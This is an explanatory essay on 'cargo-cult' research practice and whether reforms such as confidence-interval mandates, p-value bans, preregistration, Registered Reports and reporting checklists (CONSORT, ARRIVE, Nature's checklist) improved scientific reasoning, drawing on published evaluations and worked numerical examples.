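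Feynman's explanation for the neglect is only partly right. Shepard was a perfectionist who published almost nothing, so most psychologists had little to cite. Mazes were also going out of fashion. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who spent time in B. F. Skinner's laboratory as a student, recalled that Skinner dealt with stray cues by putting animals in sealed, soundproof boxes. But when Shepard submitted a monograph in 1959, an editor rejected it, saying that psychologists had long known about floor cues, though hardly anyone appears to have tested for them since Curtis. This suggests that Feynman was right about how little credit such work earned.

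### Which results do researchers check?

Feynman also described how physicists corrected Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan had used falling oil drops, and his answer was about 0.6% too low because he had the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Feynman said that each later measurement was a little higher than the last. Physicists who got a number well above Millikan's searched until they found something wrong with it. When their number was close to his, they "didn't look so hard".

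This can distort a result even if every correction is right. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, the true charge is about 1.602 and Millikan's value was 1.592. Suppose a physicist makes four measurements, each containing a mistake, and gets 1.612, 1.612, 1.592 and 1.592. Their average happens to be correct. She investigates the two high values, finds the mistake in each, and corrects both to 1.602. She leaves the other two alone because they agree with Millikan. Her two checks have made the average worse, at 1.597, although an evaluator who counted checks would give her credit for both.

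The published record fits Feynman's account only loosely. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists 1.592 for Millikan in 1913 and 1917, then 1.5924 in 1928, 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 in 1931, the last slightly above the modern value. The numbers rose within about three years, and all three later measurements used X-rays, according to SciPython's data file, so a better method explains much of the rise. The list includes only papers its compiler could obtain, and it can't rule out selective checking, since physicists would not have published the numbers they threw away. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) offers another explanation, that Millikan's selective use of his own data made his margin of error too narrow, which slowed his successors.

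*A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a clearer case. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, its g-factor, which their model predicted would be 1. They got 1.02, with an uncertainty of 0.10. The correct value is roughly 2, and other groups later got closer to it. Even in this case, nobody can say exactly where the bias came in. Feynman was probably too confident when he told the graduates that physicists no longer had "that kind of a disease", because ten years later Franklin described "bandwagon effects" in published measurements of particle properties.

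### Cargo-cult statistics

In *Cargo-cult statistics and scientific crisis*, Stark and Saltelli (2018) apply Feynman's phrase to researchers who fit models and compute p values with little idea of what the calculations assume or mean. They define cargo-cult statistics as "the ritualistic miming of statistics rather than conscientious practice". Much of their description overlaps with Gigerenzer's null ritual, but they also find the same habit among researchers who use Bayesian methods.

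A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is known before the data come in. Stark and Saltelli complain that researchers often choose priors out of convenience or habit. Some try several after seeing the data, and then the mathematics no longer applies. Hennig feared this would happen to Bayesian statistics.

Another reported mistake, in fields that include particle physics and cosmology, is to combine measurement errors as if they were independent when they are not. Independent random errors partly cancel, so researchers combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 3 and 4 units give √(3² + 4²) = 5. But if both come from the same badly calibrated instrument and push the result the same way, the total error is 7. Researchers need to know how the instrument works to tell whether the formula applies.

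Stark and Saltelli blame several groups for teaching and rewarding the habit. Introductory courses often drill students from other departments in calculation, sometimes under teachers who took similar courses. Software lets users run complicated analyses without disclosing whether they chose the hypothesis after looking at the data, or how many analyses they tried first. Stark and Saltelli doubt that built-in warnings would help much, since they might irritate users and vendors would lose sales. Some journals even require the ritual. Among other remedies, they urge statisticians to refuse to review papers that don't contain enough information to show whether the results are correct.

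Their article is an essay based largely on their own experience, and it doesn't measure how common any of this is. They also go too far when they say that such calculations are as likely to give valid inferences as cargo cults were to summon planes. The cults' rituals could never bring planes, but a researcher who runs a standard test out of habit on a well-designed randomised trial will usually get a valid p value, because whoever designed the trial did the necessary thinking.

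### Objections to the metaphor

Anthropologists describe cargo cults differently from Stark and Saltelli, who present the islanders' runways as an anthropological observation. In *Cargo cults*, Lindstrom (2018) describes a wide range of religious and political movements in Melanesia, in the south-west Pacific. Typically, a prophet promised that ancestral spirits or other powers would bring cargo if people lived in harmony and performed new or revived rituals. Cargo could mean tinned food and money, but also salvation, respect or freedom from colonial rule. The movements began before the Second World War. By 1922, people around Vailala in Papua were expecting their ancestors to return on steamships, and were marching, drilling and miming Australian tea parties. The term "cargo cult" first appeared in print in 1945, when a colonial resident used it as an insult. Most anthropologists have abandoned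 the term, though a few still defend it.

Ken Shirriff's *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025) traces many popular ideas about the cults to *Mondo Cane*, a sensationalist 1962 film. But Feynman's scene had some basis in fact, since Shirriff also cites magazine reports from the early 1970s of airstrips cut out of the forest and a landing field with a replica radio aerial. Feynman presented an occasional feature of some movements as if it were all there was to them.

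He also judged the rituals only by whether planes landed. Lindstrom recounts that some movements became churches or political organisations, and that voters elected one leader, Paliau, and the son of another, Yali, to parliament. On the island of Tanna, followers of a figure called John Frum expected American help, and American forces did arrive in 1942, but because of the war. A ritual can fail at its stated purpose and still benefit the people who perform it. The same is true in research, where Stark and Saltelli admit that cargo-cult statistics works well for getting weak papers published.

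Shirriff's other complaint is that people use the phrase in contradictory ways, as a "lazy insult". Feynman's own use was sometimes loose. He called research on teaching methods cargo-cult science partly because reading scores were hardly rising, but scores can stagnate for many reasons, and he didn't identify a fault in any particular study. His criticism of the rat experiments was more useful because he pointed to a specific fault: nobody had stopped the rats from hearing the floor. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who wrote an article against the term with Megan Higgs, adds in *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc* that the islanders were detached from Western society, whereas many producers of junk science are well connected in science and the media.

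Without the cargo-cult analogy, a critic has to say which error a step was meant to prevent and whether the step worked in this experiment. Young could explain his precautions this way because the rats found the door again when he removed them. The physicist who checked only her high measurements could not defend her average, even if each check was good. Feynman expected scientists to be this careful partly because other people would repeat their experiments, and careless researchers would lose their reputations. That risk is much smaller when nobody can repeat the work or check its conclusion.

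## Does requiring a better step cure the ritual?

Since the 1980s, several journal editors who disliked the null ritual have tried to replace it by changing what a paper must contain. Their attempts are rough experiments, because researchers can count how many authors complied and look for signs that the authors also reasoned differently. But none of these editors assigned the new rule to authors at random, so a change nearly always has another possible explanation.

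### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions of a study. Suppose trials of two blood pressure drugs both find no significant advantage over a placebo. The first drug lowers pressure by 5 points more than the placebo, with an interval from −1 to 11, and the second by 0.5 points more, with an interval from −1 to 2. The second trial has ruled out a large benefit and the first has not, which a reader can see from the intervals but not from the words "not significant". But an author can still use the interval only to check whether it includes zero, which gives the same answer as a test at the 5% level and ignores what the interval shows about the size of the effect.

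In the mid-1980s, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, then an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health*, told authors revising their papers to remove every reference to significance testing. *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think* (Fidler, Thomason and colleagues, 2004) examined 594 of the journal's articles and found that the share relying on p values alone fell from 63% to 5%, while the share reporting confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. Rothman was stricter at *Epidemiology*, the journal he founded in 1990. *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* (Fidler, 2006) reports that over 90% of *Epidemiology*'s articles in 2000 gave intervals and none gave a p value. Yet Fidler and colleagues called the compliance superficial, because very few authors referred to the intervals when they drew their conclusions.

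Some of those authors may have had a good reason. An interval around each group's average doesn't directly show whether the groups differ. If the averages are 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1, the two intervals run from about 8 to 12 and from about 11 to 15. They overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero. This reason applies more to psychologists, who often draw error bars around each average, than to epidemiologists, who usually report an interval for the comparison.

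Geoffrey Loftus had less success than Rothman when he edited *Memory & Cognition* in the 1990s. He encouraged authors to publish figures with error bars and to avoid significance tests. The share of articles with such figures reached 47% under him and then declined. Authors rarely used the error bars to interpret their results, and nearly all of them still reported significance tests. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *There's Life Beyond .05*, the editors who followed him returned to significance testing.

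Rothman told authors to change, whereas Loftus only encouraged them to, but Rothman also had more help. Other leading medical journals made similar changes in the same decade, an international committee of medical editors endorsed them, and statisticians quickly wrote a textbook with software for calculating confidence intervals. Fidler notes that psychologists got comparable textbooks only in the early 2000s. In 2003, about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals reported confidence intervals, while 98% of empirical articles in ten leading psychology journals still reported significance tests. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, even authors in medicine still usually base their interpretation on significance.

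Psychologists who study whether one thing affects another through an intermediate step mostly used a program that printed confidence intervals where they would normally expect p values, so they needed no persuading to use intervals. The statistics blog Data Colada looked at the ten most recent articles in a leading journal that cited the program's source. All ten used the interval only to decide whether there was an effect, and none discussed the effect's size or how precisely the study had measured it. One concluded that there was no effect because the interval included zero, although it also included large effects. The sample is small, but the articles were consecutive, so the blogger did not pick the worst.

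The format can still make a difference. Fidler gave ecology students the results of a small study that had found a sizeable but non-significant effect. When the results came as a significance test, 44% of the students took them as evidence of no effect, compared with 18% when they came as a confidence interval. This is some of the best evidence that a better step can improve reasoning directly, even among students with little training.

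A second set of experiments was less encouraging. Fidler asked 180 psychology and ecology students what a confidence interval was. Only 22% picked the correct description, and 73% thought that a 90% interval is wider than a 95% interval from the same data, when it is narrower. Fidler could not tell whether intervals themselves confused the students or they had just not seen many. She pointed out that reformers had recommended intervals for decades, partly because people misunderstand p values, with hardly any evidence that people understand intervals better.

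### Banning the p value

In 2015 the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* went further and banned significance tests and confidence intervals. Authors had to remove p values, test statistics and any statement about significance before publication. The editors instead required strong descriptive statistics, including effect sizes, and encouraged larger samples. They hoped to free authors from the "stultified structure" of null hypothesis thinking.

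Fricker and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, read the 31 papers that the journal published in 2016. Authors mostly complied with the ban on p values, although a few p values were still published. One paper presented a "c-value" as an alternative to the usual methods, which Fricker and colleagues recognised as a p value calculated by resampling the data.

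Seven of the papers reported Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A reader can't interpret d without knowing how much it might vary by chance. If two groups of 20 people differ by d = 0.4, the p value is about 0.21, but if two groups of 200 differ by the same amount, it is below 0.001. Fricker and colleagues used the sample sizes to calculate the missing p values, and half of the 64 effects were not significant at the 5% level.

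Once p values were gone, some authors wrote as though chance could not explain their results. One paper's title said that the effect of social protest on people's belief in justice depends on how strongly they identify with the protesters' group. The estimate supporting this claim was 0.10, with a standard error of 0.08, so a 95% interval would run from about −0.06 to 0.26. The paper's graph showed only a narrow part of the scale, which made the difference look larger. Elsewhere, an author spent a page interpreting differences between group averages, one of which had a p value of about 0.4.

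Fricker and colleagues did not compare these papers with papers from before the ban, so they can't show that the ban made overstatement more common. Social psychologists overstated plenty of results when they had p values. But the ban clearly didn't stop them, and it made overstatement harder for readers to spot. Fricker and colleagues also noticed that authors' first descriptions of their effects mostly matched the results a 5% test would have given. They suspected that some authors had run the tests as usual and deleted them before publication, which would mean those authors had kept the ritual but hidden it from readers.

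Comparing this journal with *Epidemiology* suggests that the ban did damage because the psychology editors removed significance tests, which had shown uncertainty badly, without requiring anything else to show it. Rothman's authors gave up p values too, but his readers still had intervals to show them how uncertain each estimate was.

### Filing the plan in advance

Preregistration means publicly filing a study's hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. It is meant to prevent p-hacking, which is trying several analyses and reporting one because it is significant. Each extra analysis raises the chance of a false alarm. Preregistration should also prevent researchers from presenting a hypothesis they thought of afterwards as one they had all along. Both benefits depend on the plan being specific enough to rule something out, and on somebody comparing it with the paper.

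*Psychological Science* was among the first journals to award a badge to preregistered papers. To earn it, authors declared on a form that a plan was permanently available online, and nobody reviewed the plan. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 articles that received the badge between February 2015 and November 2017, along with their 38 plans. They had to set aside 11 plans, four because they couldn't be sure which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing, most often the statistical analysis.

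In two of the remaining 27 studies, the researchers followed their plan completely, and in one they disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that the researchers did not fully disclose. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis, in 13 studies, and to the rules for excluding participants, in 12. Changing either is among the easiest ways for a researcher to reach statistical significance.

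Many of the deviations were probably harmless. Some authors had followed a reviewer's suggestion or made a typing error in the plan, while others thought removing duplicate internet addresses was too routine to mention. Claesen and colleagues stress that a deviation is not evidence of misconduct, and that following a faulty plan would be bad statistical judgement. They also admit that their method favoured vague plans, because they recorded a deviation only when the plan and the paper clearly conflicted. This bias would be a serious flaw in any scheme that rewarded adherence, since authors could improve their scores by writing vaguer plans.

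The problem extends beyond one journal and the first few years. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson and his team analyzed 92 published papers from preregistered studies that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Only 15 followed their plans fully, and on average a paper matched 60% of what its authors had registered. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of gambling research that found undisclosed deviations in 65% of 20 studies. The review also found some evidence of improvement, as plans became more specific and authors kept to them more closely between 2017 and 2020.

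Counting deviations can't show whether preregistration improves studies. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. If preregistration prevents p-hacking, a smaller share of results should support the hypothesis in the preregistered studies. The shares were almost identical, at 69% and 68%.

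The researchers counted results differently in the two groups, which weakens that comparison. They counted one result per registered hypothesis in preregistered studies, but nearly everything in the results section of the others, because they expected the main hypothesis to be hard to identify. They think including these less important results lowered the share of positive ones in that group. If so, the share for the main hypotheses of ordinary studies may be higher than 68%, and the method could have hidden a real benefit of preregistration.

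The evidence on planning is more encouraging. Of the preregistered studies, 55% included a power analysis, compared with 23% of the others, and their median sample was 216 people rather than 116. At 80% power, a study with two equal groups can detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations with 116 people in total, and about 0.38 with 216. This suggests that some researchers were using the calculation to decide how many people to recruit. Two earlier studies cited by van den Akker and colleagues are less encouraging. In one, preregistered studies were much more likely to include a reason for their sample size, but studies that included a reason did not have larger samples. In the other, samples were no larger when the preregistration template recommended a power analysis than when it did not. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more conscientious to begin with.

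In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) observe that economists often register a trial with no analysis plan, or with one too vague to limit what they do later. Researchers can in principle detect p-hacking across a large set of papers, because it leaves too many results just past the threshold for significance and too few just short of it. Brodeur and colleagues looked for this pattern in 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. The pattern in preregistered trials did not differ meaningfully from that in the rest, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

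Economists chose whether to write complete plans, and those who did may have been less inclined to p-hack in the first place. Still, we would expect this result if the detail in the plans reduced p-hacking. A registration that gives only a trial's title, dates and main question leaves an economist free to try different control variables, exclusions and subgroups, while a complete plan prevents this, at least if a referee reads it.

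### Does a plan make anyone think?

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) reject both of the usual arguments for preregistration. The strong argument is that it solves statistical problems, such as the growing risk of a false positive when researchers run many tests. The weak argument is that it prompts researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They reply that a test can tell researchers something about a theory only to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory, so better statistical technique helps little when the match is poor. They also see no reason why preregistering a plan should lead anyone to a better theory.

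The experiment on how children judge the area of rectangles fits this argument. Even if Anderson and Cuneo had preregistered "no interaction" as the prediction of the adding rule, tested it as planned, and reported everything, their test would still have been too weak to detect multiplying, and they would have overlooked the shape of the children's curves.

Preregistration's defenders mostly make a more modest claim. Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, argue that it makes clear which parts of a study the researchers planned, by reducing flexibility they might not notice. They add that planning takes practice, and that writing up the results honestly takes judgement and humility. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of the critics' paper, defends the practice as "harm reduction".

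In slides for a talk on preregistration, Lakens (2025) repeats a colleague's complaint that most objections to it are "half-baked" and already answered, and observes that different critics object for opposite reasons. That may be true, but disagreement among critics doesn't show that they are all wrong. He also cites a survey in which researchers named better planning and transparency as the main benefits and time as the main obstacle. Time matters here because a vague plan is quicker to write than a detailed one and can earn the same badge.

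The two sides are largely arguing about different failures. Nosek and colleagues are right that readers can judge a p value better when they know which analyses were planned, and the economists' results suggest that detailed plans restrain researchers. These benefits don't depend on having a better theory, and Szollosi and colleagues are right that preregistration won't produce one. They seem too doubtful of the weak argument, given that preregistered psychology studies have larger samples, but choosing a sample size is much easier than working out what a theory predicts.

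### Accepting the paper before the results exist

In a Registered Report, a journal sends the hypotheses and methods to reviewers before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish the findings whatever they turn out to be. According to The Transmitter, the neuroscience journal *Cortex* was the first to offer the format, in 2013. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a better control before data collection, when the advice is most useful. Because the editor has already accepted the paper, the researchers don't need a significant result to get it published.

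In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. According to van den Akker and colleagues' summary, 44% of the Registered Reports supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers.

Simple arithmetic suggests that 96% is the odder figure. If every hypothesis in a literature were true and every study had 80% power, 80% of the tests would be significant. If half the hypotheses were true, the share would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%, or 42.5%, which is close to the figure for Registered Reports. Nobody knows how many hypotheses were true, so the match may be a coincidence. Scheel and colleagues also counted partial support as positive, which raises both figures. But psychologists whose studies typically have around 50% power could not find what they predicted 96% of the time if they tested honestly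 and published every result.

The format probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 52 points. Researchers may choose a Registered Report when they doubt a hypothesis, for example to repeat a famous experiment that they suspect was a fluke. They have less reason to choose it when they expect the hypothesis to succeed, since an ordinary journal will probably accept that paper anyway. Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", and did not match them to the Registered Reports by topic. Two other comparisons, which grouped Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies, found smaller gaps, of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%.

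The remaining gap could also have two causes. Researchers may stop p-hacking because they gain nothing from it, or they may behave as before while editors publish negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Either would give readers a more accurate picture of the evidence, but only the first would be a change in how researchers work. We can't tell which happened from the share of positive results.

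### What did the more effective reforms change?

The psychologist Rouder argued in his talk *Has The Replication Crisis Led to Better Methods?* that the reforms that followed the failed replications of the 2010s have "created new rituals" that do little for good inference. He borrowed the idea from Gigerenzer and illustrated it with studies that use correlations to examine differences between people. He argued that even a correlation takes skill and insight to estimate and interpret.

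The kind of case he is worried about is easy to construct. Suppose that two mental abilities have a true correlation of 0.6, but that only 40% of the variation in scores on each test reflects real differences between people. Noise in the tests would shrink the expected correlation between scores to 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.4), or 0.24. A researcher could preregister the study, recruit 1,000 people, and report a confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.30. She would have done everything the reformers asked, and might still conclude that the two abilities have little to do with each other. To avoid that mistake, she would have to ask how well her tests measure the abilities, which none of those steps requires.

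Rouder's summary of the talk doesn't measure how common such cases are. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* takes the opposite view, describing the same period as a "credibility revolution". Rouder's criticism fits the badges awarded for vague plans and the intervals that authors used as p values. It fits complete analysis plans and Registered Reports less well, because the results published under them do look different.

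Authors could satisfy the less effective reforms after seeing the results, without changing anything they had done. A program can print a confidence interval as easily as a p value, and an author can delete a p value in seconds. A vague plan has to be written before the data come in, but it allows almost any analysis the author later prefers. But an economist with a complete plan can't switch to a more flattering analysis without contradicting a public document, and researchers who submit a Registered Report have little reason to switch.

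When reforms are optional, careless researchers are most likely to avoid the demanding ones, so the good results of those reforms may partly reflect who volunteered. A journal could test this by offering Registered Reports to a random half of the researchers who propose a study, then comparing everything both halves find, published or not. Making the format compulsory without such a test would bring in researchers who had avoided it, and perhaps reviewers less interested in reading plans closely.

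Early acceptance removes the reward for significance, but reviewers still have to judge the question. If Anderson and Cuneo had submitted their rectangle study as a Registered Report, a reviewer could have sketched the curves that adding and multiplying predict and warned them, before they tested any children, that their analysis was likely to miss the difference. A reviewer who only checked that the plan named a hypothesis, a sample size and a statistical test would have approved it.

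## Do reporting checklists make studies better?

A reporting checklist sets out what authors must state in a paper, such as how they chose the sample size and whether the people measuring the results knew who had received the treatment. Authors usually complete it when they submit or revise the paper, after the study is over. In that respect it resembles the statistical reforms that had the least effect, but it has a more modest purpose. It is meant to let readers know what the researchers did.

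Completing the checklist, reporting the study fully and conducting it soundly are separate achievements, though people often take one as proof of another. A study can achieve one without the others, as with allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment from the people who enrol patients. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug may hold back someone very ill and enrol someone healthier. Suppose half the patients in a trial of a useless drug have a 40% risk of dying and the other half have a 10% risk. If both groups contain the same mixture, 25% of each will die. If the doctor's choices leave the drug group with 40% high-risk patients and the comparison group with 60%, the death rates will be 22% and 28%, and the useless drug will seem to prevent about a fifth of deaths.

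Researchers can prevent this by having a central office give out each assignment only after the patient has joined. Tikka, Verbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of reporting and risk of bias*, note that a central system is harder to compromise than a local one, such as envelopes kept at the clinic. The table describes three imaginary trials.

| What the researchers did | Completed the checklist? | Reported the method? | Hid the assignments? |
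|---|---|---|---|
| Telephoned a central office for each assignment, wrote only "we randomised the patients", and returned no checklist | No | No | Yes |
| Kept the list of assignments in an open drawer, said so in the paper, and returned no checklist | No | Yes | No |
| Kept the list in an open drawer, wrote only "we randomised the patients", and entered "page 6" beside the item on the checklist | Yes | No | No |

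An editor who judges trials by their checklists would credit only the researchers who wrote "page 6", even though the researchers who telephoned a central office ran the only trial that the doctor's choices could not bias.

### CONSORT and the journals that endorse it

The best-known reporting checklist is CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. An international group of trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors published it in 1996 and has revised it since. It comes with a flow diagram in which authors show how many people entered the trial, dropped out and were included in the analysis. By 2012, more than 600 journals had endorsed it.

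Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The review covered 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, on 27 measures of how completely papers reported their trials. The endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant. An earlier conference summary of the same review, *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* (Turner, Moher and colleagues, 2011), had reported seven significant differences. The final version used 99% confidence intervals instead of 95% ones because many of the evaluations were weak, which probably explains the lower count.

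Papers in endorsing journals adequately described allocation concealment 1.81 times as often as papers in non-endorsing journals, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.61. They also did clearly better at explaining the sample size and how the researchers generated the random sequence. At a ratio of 1.81, if 20% of papers in non-endorsing journals described allocation concealment adequately, only about 36% would in endorsing journals.

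None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment. Journals choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that do may also have more staff or attract more careful authors. But a journal could count as endorsing CONSORT just by recommending it in its instructions, and Turner and colleagues could not find out which editors checked that authors had followed it. The review may therefore have understated CONSORT's effect when editors enforce it. Three of the summary's five authors sat on the executive of the CONSORT Group and a fourth worked for the group, which they declared. Most importantly, the evaluations measured what researchers reported about allocation concealment, so the researchers who kept their list in an open drawer could have helped to raise that figure by reporting this.

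Authors can also mention CONSORT without following it. Grüßer, Eißing and colleagues (2023), in *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19*, scored 127 trials from the first year of publications on the disease. The typical paper met 61% of the checklist's requirements in journals that endorsed CONSORT and 47% elsewhere. But the median was 54.3% both for the 31 papers whose authors mentioned CONSORT and for the other 96. After adjusting for the journal's impact factor and a few other characteristics, Grüßer and colleagues found that papers mentioning CONSORT scored about nine points higher. With so few papers in that group, we can't easily know which comparison to trust. Either way, readers could tell little from a mention of CONSORT about how much of the checklist the authors had followed.

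The flow diagram spread faster than the rest of CONSORT. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time?* (To, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined trials in ten prominent medical journals. In the five specialised journals, the share of papers with a flow diagram rose from 7% in 1995 to 84% in 2010, with most of the rise after 2005. Over the same fifteen years, the share with a high score on a standard quality scale went from 37% to 33%. That scale awards points for describing randomisation, blinding and dropouts, so it also measures reporting. The specialised journals' descriptions of allocation concealment did improve, but less, from 30% of papers to 53%. Authors can draw a flow diagram in an afternoon from numbers they already have, and a missing diagram is the first omission an editor will notice.

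### A randomised trial of a checklist

ARRIVE, published in 2010, is a similar checklist for experiments on live animals. Many journals endorsed it, but reporting hardly improved. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested whether asking authors to complete the checklist would help. Their trial, known as IICARus, provides much stronger evidence about cause and effect than the comparisons between journals.

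Researchers working with *PLOS ONE*, a large online journal, randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts describing animal experiments either to the usual editorial process or to a request for a completed checklist. The manuscripts were assigned between March and June 2015. An email told authors in the checklist group that their manuscript could not go forward until they returned the checklist, giving the page where they had dealt with each item. In fact, staff asked twice and let the manuscript through if they still had not received it. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the study.

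The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the usual process and 332 from the checklist group. Trained assessors who did not know each paper's group then checked the papers against the 38 parts of ARRIVE. Two assessed each paper separately, and a third settled their disagreements.

The trial's main outcome was full compliance, which no paper in either group achieved. That is a very demanding standard, since a paper with a 90% chance of meeting each of 38 independent requirements would meet all of them less than 2% of the time. The share of relevant requirements that the typical paper met is more informative. It was 36.8% under the usual process and 39.5% when authors were asked for the checklist, even though authors returned the checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in that group.

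Only one of the 38 parts improved significantly. The share of papers giving details of animal husbandry, such as food, temperature and hours of light, rose from 52% to 74%. An author can add these details by asking whoever looks after the animals. They can matter, but readers checking for the main sources of bias learn much more from knowing whether researchers assigned the animals at random, or whether the person measuring the results knew which animals had been treated.

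Reporting of those more important items improved less, and unevenly. The share of papers reporting whether animals were assigned at random rose from 29% to 42%, and the share explaining the sample size rose from 3.5% to 7.5%. Reports of blinded assessment stayed at 19%. Hair and colleagues had not planned to analyse randomisation separately and did not test the increase. Their counts imply a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 20 percentage points for it, so chance alone does not explain it very well. Their main analysis missed the increase because it combined randomisation and blinding in a single item.

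So the request probably had a small effect beyond husbandry. Only 5 papers from the usual process and 3 from the checklist group reported all four items that a 2012 consensus statement had identified as most important: randomisation, blinding, a sample-size calculation and any exclusion of animals. Manuscripts in the checklist group also spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the usual process.

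### Why did the Nature journals do better?

In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring life sciences authors to complete a shorter, ten-item checklist while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers submitted before and after the change, and matched them with papers on similar topics in other journals. Among papers describing animal experiments, the share reporting all four key items rose from none of 203 to 31 of 189, or 16%. In the other journals, one paper did so before May 2013 and one afterwards.

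Sixteen per cent is still far below the researchers' target of 80%, and reports of experiments on cells and tissue improved much less. But compliance with individual items rose a lot. Papers could meet the blinding requirement by reporting either that the researchers had been blinded or that they had not. The table gives the share of animal papers that met two of the requirements each way.

| | Before May 2013 | After May 2013 |
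|---|---|---|
| Reported blinding | 4% | 23% |
| Addressed blinding, among papers that reported none | 2% | 55% |
| Reported a sample-size calculation | 2% | 15% |
| Addressed the calculation, among papers that reported none | 2% | 58% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from authors who acknowledged that they had not taken a precaution. After the change, 27 papers reported a calculation and 90 mentioned the subject but had not done one. A paper could satisfy the checklist by stating that the researchers had done no randomisation, blinding or calculation, provided it also reported any excluded animals.

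Authors completed the checklist during revision, when most of their experiments were over. So even the rise in reported blinding, from 4% to 23%, is more likely to come from authors reporting blinding they had already done than from laboratories suddenly doing more of it. Some may have blinded the extra experiments that reviewers requested, but that could hardly explain the whole increase.

The study was not randomised, and the journals introduced the checklist as part of a wider change of policy, so the study can't isolate the checklist's effect. A general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement, though, because the other journals did not improve. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell*. It found no significant change in either journal in how often papers reported the sex of the animals, so even at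 *Nature* the checklist did not improve the reporting of every item.

Several differences could explain why *PLOS ONE* had less success. Its checklist was nearly four times as long, and authors received it on submission, when most were still far from acceptance. An author revising a paper for a Nature journal has more reason to answer carefully. Hair and colleagues suspect that the lack of checking mattered most, but they also recommend fewer items. They cite earlier evidence that reporting improves when somebody assesses it during peer review.

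Announcing a rule hasn't been enough at other journals. After a 2016 audit found poor statistical reporting in the *Journal of Neurophysiology*, its publisher twice updated the instructions to authors and made several practices compulsory or strongly recommended. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* reports an audit of 580 papers that the journal published in 2019 and 2020. Several practices had not improved or had become worse, and 40% of the papers did not define their threshold for statistical significance.

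### Have the trials themselves improved?

Reviewers usually judge whether a trial was sound by rating its risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result. Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues (2021), in *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, used a machine-learning program to rate far more trials than people could read. Between trials published in the early 1990s and those published from 2010 onwards, the average estimated risk from poor allocation concealment fell from 63% to 51%, and the risk from a poorly generated random sequence fell from 54% to 36%. They note that Dechartres and colleagues (2017) had found improvements in the same two areas in 20,920 trials from Cochrane reviews.

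Medical researchers may well run better trials now, but fuller reporting alone could produce the whole of the apparent improvement in concealment. The program put trials with a high risk in the same category as those with an unclear risk, and a trial can be unclear simply because its authors left something out. Suppose that 60 of every 100 trials properly hid their assignments in both periods. If researchers reported doing so in 37 of those 60 trials in the 1990s and in 49 later, the number rated high or unclear would fall from 63 to 51.

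The program was also often wrong about individual papers. It agreed with human reviewers about allocation concealment 71% of the time, though Vinkers and colleagues point out that human reviewers often disagree with each other. The large sample makes random errors matter less, but it can't remove the confusion between high and unclear risk. Not every rating improved. The estimated risk of bias from patients and staff knowing who received which treatment has risen since 2000, possibly because more trials now test non-drug treatments, which are harder to disguise.

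Reviewers often rate a trial's risk of bias as unclear. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* covered 989 trials in Cochrane reviews, and reviewers had rated 61% of them unclear for allocation concealment. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* examined 4,715 acupuncture trials and reported unclear and high risk separately. For allocation concealment, 63% were unclear and 20% were at high risk. The share at high risk did not fall significantly over five decades for any type of bias the study tracked.

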